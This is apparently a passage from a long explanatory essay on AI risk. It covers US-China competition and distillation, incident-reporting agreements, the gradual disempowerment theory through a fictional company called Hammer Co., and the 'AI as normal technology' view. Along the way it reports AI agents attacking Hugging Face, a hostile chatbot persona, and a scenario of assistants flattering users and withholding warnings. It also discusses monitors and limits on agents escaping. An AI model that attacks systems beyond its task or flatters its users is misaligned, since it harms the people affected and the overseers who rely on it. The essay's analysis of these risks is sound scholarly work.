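Like Aguirre, Rendall and colleagues think a government might attack a rival that was close to gaining a decisive lead. Countries that feared such a shift in power have started preventive wars before.

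However, officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a large programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to go to war over what looks like harmless research. But in 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again, especially if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

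This has already had one mild test. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a public filing that it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster AI research, and as far as outsiders know, no government responded with sabotage. This suggests that early signs of runaway progress need not start a war, but the evidence is weak because a doubled pace is far from a decisive lead and officials may not have believed the filing.

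Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter countries from seeking dominance through AI. That would require each side to know roughly how advanced the other's AI was, and both to agree on what level of progress would trigger sabotage. Otherwise a country could pass that threshold without knowing it, or attack a rival that hadn't.

War could also start in a more ordinary way, over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own. The more both governments believe AI will decide the balance of power, the more they will think they have to lose in a crisis over the island.

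### Whether slowing down hands China the lead

Many people who accept these dangers still oppose slowing down, because they expect China to keep developing AI and overtake the US. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the US was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, tested this reply in late 2026. Epoch AI had found that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months on average, judging by release dates. The think tank IFP had calculated that leading American companies, which have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, should be about 13 months ahead based on past trends. IFP estimated that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through *distillation*, which means training a model on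 the outputs of a more capable one. ChinaTalk concludes that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is cheap because the developer doesn't have to build the stronger model's abilities from scratch. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anthropic attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to its architecture.

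Followers can also copy methods that a leader has already paid to test, and buy training tasks and data for much less a few months later. Spies can steal research secrets or whole models. ChinaTalk compares these advantages to *drafting*, in which a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

IFP's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose in a slowdown. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of lead. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would eventually lose about three months of their lead. They would have to give up three quarters to lose all of it, assuming that Chinese companies gained as much from following as they do now. ChinaTalk likewise expects limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the lead but probably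 not eliminate it.

### A six-month release delay

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make American companies test each new model for an extra six months before releasing it, while they keep developing better ones at full speed. If following American companies saves China about six months, the rule would also delay Chinese companies by about six months, because they would be learning from older models.

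The table starts from a seven-month gap and ignores the time for which American companies already hold models back.

| Case | China's gap to the best released US model | China's gap to the best US model in development |
|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | 7 months | 7 months |
| The delay costs China six months, as ChinaTalk supposes | 7 months | 13 months |
| It costs China three months | 4 months | 10 months |
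| It costs China nothing | 1 month | 7 months |

Even if the delay didn't slow China at all, the US would keep its lead in what it could build, but users of American models would have less of an advantage over users of Chinese ones. A longer delay would narrow the gap between released models further, because it can't slow Chinese companies by more than they gain from following American ones. After a 12-month delay, that gap would be about one month.

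The example assumes that Chinese companies cannot learn from unreleased models. But as Christiano warns, they could steal one, and a stolen model would be more valuable to them if it were further ahead of anything on sale. They may also depend less on distillation than before. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If so, delaying a release would hold Chinese companies back less, though without distillation they should already be further behind. ChinaTalk doubts that the safeguards will keep working, because resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and distillers can still collect the code a model writes when its reasoning is hidden.

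Another objection is that Chinese companies might make up for their lack of chips by finding more efficient methods. They have found some important ones, but ChinaTalk points out that companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and that American companies can also adopt Chinese discoveries. The estimate of how much distillation helps is less certain, because it relies on limited evidence, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

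Delaying a model's release would also do little about accidents inside companies. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### How large a lead is enough

In November the US government restricted one of the ways Chinese companies keep up, with a new rule that requires many overseas data centres to get a licence before renting them large amounts of advanced American computing power. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the companies, reports that Z.ai's next flagship model is late, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and that the rule could delay it until 2027. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine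 months.

If the US can slow down only as far as its lead allows, a longer lead should make slowing down easier. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the US "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Amodei makes a similar argument, and Anthropic supports tighter chip controls and action against distillation, partly to avoid what it calls a destabilising neck-and-neck contest.

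Nobody has said how long a lead over China would be enough. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. She argues that fear of China draws on supposed advantages that matter little at the AI frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but electricity can't replace missing chips. Many people also worry that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

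If Qian is right, the US may keep extending its lead without ever using any of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues make a related criticism of Aschenbrenner, who assumed that the US government would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

### How hard China is racing

Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They don't see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the US. Most Chinese companies also let anyone download their best models, which would be unusual for a secret programme.

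China's shortage of chips is well established, but it is evidence of the country's capabilities more than its intentions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Chinese industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with the chipmaker Huawei on a domestic alternative. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

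China's AI companies also have far less money to reinvest. The six leading ones together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The Chinese state could make up the difference if it treated superintelligence as a national emergency, but a large secret project would still need chips that China doesn't have.

Chinese policy has sometimes slowed companies down. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese regulation, recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Companies must still run many tests before a release, but most of the work concerns political and social content. This shows that Beijing will delay AI for something it cares about, but not that it would do so to prevent a loss of control.

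The evidence for a commercial race to catch up is better. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted in June that China would match Claude Mythos by the end of the year. The White House said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If these companies came close to the frontier, their government might become more ambitious.

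Washington hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The November rule tightened the controls, and Trump has since said he wants China to get only older chips.

Chinese critics object that the United States is telling China to hold back while also trying to keep it behind. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai complains in *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) that American companies portray a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new chip rule. The critics' objection has some force against Amodei's plan in particular, since he wants democracies to keep their lead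 "as large as possible" while they slow down. China would be agreeing to stay in second place under this plan, even if it made everyone safer.

### What the two governments have agreed

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Five days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly the same, though the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

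Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account quoted there says only that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If China confirmed Bessent's version, it would extend that agreement to other major military actions.

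On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This was a change, since he had long argued that regulation would help China. But he did not say what the guardrails would require or when the two sides would negotiate them (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

The incident channel is more concrete, but a government can only share what it knows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. A company may also not know right away that it caused an incident. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing could have spent that week investigating what looked like an American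 cyberattack, while officials in Washington had nothing to tell them.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding once a company had identified the cause. The dialogue might do more in the long run. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than this, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

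### The nuclear precedent

As Aguirre notes, the US and the Soviet Union managed to limit their weapons once both understood how disastrous a nuclear war would be. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said jointly in 1985 that such a war could not be won, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

There is no such shared belief about AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this has a strong reason to race. It might change its mind if it expected that nobody could stay far ahead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the idea that the winner would take everything, since the most popular model among users of one coding tool changed almost every month in 2025. A government might also change its mind if it expected the winner to lose control of its own AI. But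 the evidence that a superintelligence would escape control is mostly theoretical, whereas people had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

An AI agreement would also be harder to verify than the arms agreement of 1972, under which each side could count the other's missile silos and submarines from satellites. Satellite images couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, so later treaties assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. Inspectors of AI development could count chips and large data centres, which are hard to hide, but couldn't tell from outside whether the chips were serving customers or training a more dangerous model. A stolen copy of a model might fit on a few hard drives. Limits based on counting chips would also weaken over time, like Aguirre's caps, and Rendall and colleagues expect superintelligence to become possible eventually on widely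 available hardware.

An international monopoly would avoid some of these problems. In 1946 the US proposed one in the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work. The US would have kept its bombs until the system was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the US to give them up first. China will raise a similar objection to any plan for AI that starts from the present American lead.

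Smaller kinds of cooperation have worked even between enemies. During the Cold War, the US shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries have the same reason to share solutions to alignment, since none of them wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The comparison isn't exact, because alignment methods, unlike locks on bombs, often make the technology itself more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made AI both better aligned and more useful. Governments could start by sharing work that gives a rival less competitive help, such as tests for deception or ways to keep agents from escaping.

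## Losing influence without an accident: the gradual disempowerment theory

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebelled. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand work and decisions to AI for sensible reasons, until people no longer had enough influence to take them back. Tests for deception and ways to keep agents from escaping protect people against a different danger, AI systems that misbehave. Aguirre predicts a similar loss of control for managers and generals, but Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to whole economies, states and cultures.

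*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because someone who hires an accountant can still fire him.

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence just because institutions need them. A government that ruins its workforce loses tax revenue, and a company that nobody will work for has to close. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

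The theory assumes that AI will become better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones. For example, someone using a calculator still has to know what to calculate. If AI can do the harder work too, people may have no other work to move to. If people keep an advantage in enough jobs, institutions will still need them, and most of the theory fails.

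People are both the economy's main workers and its main customers. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If companies stop paying wages, households have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what households want. People could lose influence this way and still get richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while households' share of spending falls from 70% to 10%. Households would spend 43% more, but companies would mostly serve other companies. In a worse version, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

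States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers has to educate them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that runs on AI to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend much of their oil money on their citizens. They fit the theory better as countries where people live comfortably but have little political power.

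Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any and remains one. This suggests that oil money makes it easier for a government to withhold power from citizens than to take it away once they have it. It also supports *Position*'s advice to pass the tax early, while governments still need their citizens. The comparison is limited, however, because Norway still needs its workers and a fully automated state would not.

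The argument about culture is the most speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed living believers, which limits the damage they can do. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have children, have almost died out. If AI systems create, choose and pass on ideas, an idea could spread without being good for anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

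### Why one institution may not rescue another

If people could no longer earn a living, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to stop the government from acting, as tobacco companies did for decades. A government that protected citizens from manipulative AI content would gain control over what they read.

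*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on elections and public trust, but researchers disagree about how large that effect is.

These connections could also work in people's favour. The economy, the state and culture all serve people fairly well now, so each might help keep the others that way. For the theory to hold, something must push all three away from serving people, and the proposed cause is competition.

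### How a company stops deciding

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a fictional manufacturer, Hammer Co., that replaces its workers with robots because its competitor has done so. Competition also affects how the company makes decisions. Suppose Hammer Co. makes 1,000 decisions a day about prices, orders and suppliers. An AI system proposes each one, and 20 managers check them, which gives them almost ten minutes per decision. Each manager costs $400 a day. The company sells 20,000 hammers a day, so checking costs 40 cents per hammer, and the company's profit is 30 cents per hammer.

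1. A competitor with the same costs cuts its managers from 20 to two. It saves 36 cents per hammer and lowers its price by that amount.
2. Hammer Co. has to match the price to keep its customers, and now loses 6 cents on every hammer.
3. It cuts its own managers to two. Each now has 500 decisions to check a day, or 58 seconds for each.
4. Nobody can investigate a supplier in 58 seconds, so the managers approve nearly everything.
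5. After a few years, nobody at the company has any practice in making these decisions. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who don't practise a skill lose it and come to rely on the AI.

Human review is now a formality, although nobody set out to abolish it. Hammer Co. could not have refused alone, because it would have lost $1,200 a day until its money ran out. Both companies make 30 cents per hammer again, so neither ended up better off. Customers gained, which is one reason voters might not object. Unlike the companies in Gan's model, these two have no shared catastrophe to fear, so they have little reason to agree on a limit.

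The example assumes that the managers' checks rarely catch an expensive mistake. If they often did, the company that kept its managers would win. Competition therefore removes people fastest where the AI is most reliable, at least by the measures companies use.

### What different rules would change

A law requiring a person to sign off every decision would change nothing, because Hammer Co.'s two managers already do that. A law that also limited each manager to 50 sign-offs a day would force both companies to keep 20 managers, and neither could undercut the other. But a foreign company could still sell hammers for 36 cents less unless the law covered imports too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such a rule costs, the harder companies will try to get round it. Managers with ten minutes per decision might still approve everything. A regulator could test them by slipping in deliberate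 mistakes, as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons.

Liability works differently, because it gives companies a financial reason to check the AI's work. Full review costs Hammer Co. an extra $7,200 a day. Suppose it would prevent one mistake every 100 days, and each mistake would cost outsiders $1 million. That harm averages $10,000 a day, so if the company had to pay for it, keeping its managers would save money. If the mistake happened only once every 200 days, the average would be $5,000 a day, and it would be cheaper to dismiss the managers and pay the damages. Liability therefore protects human review only while the AI makes enough costly mistakes. It doesn't cover a general loss of human influence, because no single company causes that and nobody could prove their share of the damage in court.

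Ownership mostly decides who gets the money. If its workers owned Hammer Co., they would receive the profits, but they would still lose 6 cents per hammer if they kept all the managers. A single owner of both companies could keep full human review without being undercut, but would have to want it enough to spend an extra $14,400 a day. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting what AI systems may own. Humans would then keep the property, but they could still let AI make all the decisions about it.

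### Aligned with whom

Hammer Co.'s AI does exactly what the company wants. The company's customers might also have perfectly aligned assistants, which add to the pressure on Hammer Co. by finding the cheapest hammers. Each user gets what they asked for, but nobody has asked any of these systems to preserve people's influence over the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research into "ecosystem alignment", which means preserving human values and influence across a network of people, institutions and AI systems. Their suggestions include AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf, faster democratic procedures, and a requirement that AI output be understandable to people. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

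An online critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that ordinary alignment could help more than the theory suggests. If assistants were truthful and extremely capable, they could warn people where events were heading and help them agree on a response. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so not many people would have to agree. At Hammer Co., an assistant could explain the problem to the owners and help both companies lobby for the limit of 50 decisions.

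In his reply, Kulveit said that large institutions will align their AI with themselves rather than with the people nominally in charge. If a government's AI systems served the state as a whole, the president would have little to do except approve their work. He compared such leaders to the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes that he has no say over. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship.

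Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to him. The British monarchy therefore shows that someone can keep a title after losing its power, but it is a poor example of losing power without a fight.

### Whether people would keep their property and votes

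The strongest objection is that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore predicts that power would end up with a small group of people rather than pass from humanity altogether. It guesses that if alignment were solved, everyone losing power would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic calls these notes very rough, but the guess exposes a gap in the theory. Kulveit and colleagues give a much better explanation of why institutions would stop needing ordinary people than of how the leaders of those institutions would lose control.

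For most people, it might not matter much whether a few billionaires or no humans at all were in charge, because someone without a job or savings would have little influence either way.

Kulveit replies that property depends on a state willing to enforce it. That is already true, but people who lose their savings today can go back to work. If nobody needed their labour, people who lived only on investments or state payments couldn't do that. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone investments, and letting them spend only the returns. They would depend less on what each new government decided to pay them, though they would still need a state that respected their property.

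Wealth may also fail to protect its owners when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, even though the landowners were rich when it began. When Kulveit posted the paper on a forum, Matthew Barnett used the same example to argue that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing, since few people regret the aristocracy's decline. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants could still work and vote. Barnett's comparison is stronger for someone who thinks AI systems could have interests that matter as much as ours.

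People would also keep their votes, and AI could help them use those votes well, for example by explaining a 900-page bill to every voter. It could also help them draft objections to planning decisions. But companies and governments would have the same tools and usually more computing power, so citizens could become more capable and still lose influence. Votes matter most while human officials and soldiers carry out the winner's orders and could refuse illegal ones, which is another reason to pass protective laws early.

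### Whether slow change leaves time to respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that society can deal with a gradual problem as it appears. People will understand the problem better once it has begun, and more capable AI could help them solve it. By contrast, a coup or an AI takeover might become visible only once it is too late to stop.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would fight back long before they lost control. He objects that the theory includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. He also expects countries to follow different paths, because the European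 Union protects workers more than the United States does.

Jedlička's complaint about feedback is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether institutions could correct one another and explain why this might fail. His examples also support their theory in one respect. The writers had bargaining power because the studios needed them, and a strike achieves little against an employer that can do without its workers. The machine-breakers had no lasting success, as he concedes. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, before employers can replace the people who resist. His alternative isn't reassuring either, because he expects serious social conflict.

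National differences may not last if countries compete. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up being those whose citizens have the least power. "Gradual" disempowerment could also happen quickly if AI keeps improving at the pace METR found at Anthropic.

The theory may be most convincing when AI is neither hostile nor fully aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes such a scenario to test its own objections to the theory. About 20 AI companies compete for customers, who prefer assistants that flatter them. The companies gradually stop selling assistants that give unwelcome warnings, and people come to believe that handing over control is harmless or even admirable. Those who disagree have to use the same AI systems to keep up. The critic found this scenario more persuasive than expected but still unlikely, because companies need AI to be truthful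 wherever customers can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Technology matters as much as competition in this scenario, because people could notice the danger much more easily if developers knew how to make AI reliably truthful.

Some alignment researchers set the problem aside because they expect future aligned AI to solve it. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* lists this as one way people avoid the subject. The expectation is reasonable if truthful AI arrives first and people want to hear what it tells them, but in the flattery scenario neither happens.

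### What researchers have measured

Nobody can yet test the theory's main claim directly, because no country has stopped needing its workers. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, study the process mathematically for the research organisation RAND. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes three ways people could lose their say:

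- Organisations automate a decision and leave people out.
- AI systems become members of the group that decides.
- People still decide, but AI chooses the options they see.

The last is the hardest to notice. If Hammer Co.'s AI picks two suppliers out of 50 for a manager to choose between, the manager makes the final choice but never learns about the other 48.

The largest empirical study is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), two of whose authors also worked on the original paper. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. It found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though the rate was much higher in personal areas such as relationships. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, even one in 1,000 would be 100,000 a day. But the study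 measured the potential for harm to individual users, and a society could lose control of its institutions without any such conversations. For example, Hammer Co.'s managers could understand their situation perfectly and still have only 58 seconds per decision.

Figures on how many people use AI don't settle whether people are losing influence either. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that someone who lets AI write all their code has not necessarily lost any power, and suggests interviewing users to find out. Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, but that rate could fall because the AI has improved or because people have stopped checking.

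Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. This is closer to the theory's concern because it distinguishes reversible from irreversible delegation. Hammer Co. could test this by running for a week without its AI. By the fifth step, the company would fail, even though its profits were normal and a manager had signed every decision.

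## The opposing view: AI as a normal technology

Hammer Co. handed its decisions to AI within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect real organisations to take decades, particularly where mistakes could hurt people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will be transformative, like electricity or the internet, and will spread about as gradually. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

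People who hold this view accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, which goes further than the first premise of the argument for disaster. They reject the argument's conclusion because they think many obstacles stand between a capable system and a catastrophe, including customers, courts, inspectors and the slowness of large organisations.

### From invention to everyday use

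Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages, each with its own speed limits. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, might go through them like this:

| Stage | What happens | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find a new method | A model learns to find patterns in patient records |
| Innovation | A company builds a product | The model becomes a tool that warns of sepsis |
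| Adoption | People decide to use it | A hospital buys the tool, and nurses learn when to trust it |
| Diffusion | Use spreads and institutions adapt | Hospitals reorganise their wards, and regulators write rules |

Invention can be sudden, but the later stages depend on people and on how much harm mistakes can do. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important work to be like driving, where the risk of harm slows progress.

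The health software company Epic built a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet. Both failures like this and regulators make hospitals cautious about such tools.

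Diffusion can take the longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

### Adoption in 2026

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this account of the wider economy. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of businesses using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 80% in almost ten years. If it grows by the same proportion each month instead, it will take a little over four. Eight months of data aren't enough to show which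 is more likely.

The share of firms that use AI also doesn't show how much each firm uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a study from August 2024, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

Software is a harder test, because programmers took up AI early and can deliver their products instantly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the highest figure, each release now involves more than twice as much coding as before. We would expect this if writing code was never the main bottleneck, and people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users.

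Some predictions of rapid change have already failed. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls that in 2017 a man now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months. But Mounk told Narayanan that a technology on the scale of electricity still sounds fairly abnormal to him, even if it takes decades.

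### Control without solving alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger comes more from a system's power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, than from its intelligence. They would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful than try to ensure, as alignment researchers do, that powerful systems have good goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having a person approve every decision, because they expect that person either to approve everything without checking or to make the company lose business, as at Hammer Co. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as giving an AI system access only to what its task requires and making its actions reversible where possible. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge, should stop a system that crosses a safety limit. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable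 ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do most of this willingly, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

Self-driving cars are their best example. Waymo, which had a cautious reputation, pulled ahead of its rivals. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently, since it is much harder to prove that an algorithm harmed someone than that a car did. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and so omit much of what worries Rendall and colleagues about the US and China.

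Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because its true probability might be zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question. They hope research will do the same for misalignment. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues against giving such risks a low priority. The asteroid comparison is also flawed because studying an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous, while developers learn about more capable AI partly by building it.

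Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to show warning signs early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with anything important. They predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. However, the attack on Hugging Face was both dangerous and pointless, and it came after OpenAI's staff had seen early signs of trouble and let the tests continue.

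### Limiting damage instead of limiting builders

Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger comes mainly from how people use AI, so they want governments to invest in *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but spam filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud wherever the email came from. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also screen their orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the buyer had help from AI.

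"AI as Normal Technology" opposes most attempts to restrict who may build or obtain powerful AI, which it calls *nonproliferation*. It argues that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher rules to enforce the restrictions. If only a few companies could build models, a flaw in one model could also affect thousands of products at once, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

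The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain at most a few months. It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts the normal-technology view of the economy but not of safety. It concedes that slow adoption does not protect people from criminals, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to cause harm. It argues that safety then depends on whether defenders get enough help, and lists schools, hospitals and power grids among the places that are badly defended now.

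Their case for safety therefore depends on context as much as Aguirre's argument does. Both assume that AI will keep getting more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators, courts and markets to handle it, while Aguirre thinks these institutions are too weak. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with him about the US government, which they say has underinvested in resilience because that requires many agencies to work together, and the government coordinates them badly. It has not even acted on measures that both camps support, such as legal protection for independent safety researchers.

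### Dangers inside the companies

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, states their central claim most simply: benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development matters less than it seems to.

The claim that adoption takes decades is weakest inside the companies that develop AI. A hospital may take years to adopt a new model, but an AI company's own researchers can start using it as soon as it works, because they don't have to wait for a regulator and already know how to use it. METR judged that by late 2026, when only about a fifth of American firms used AI at all, AI was already the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress.

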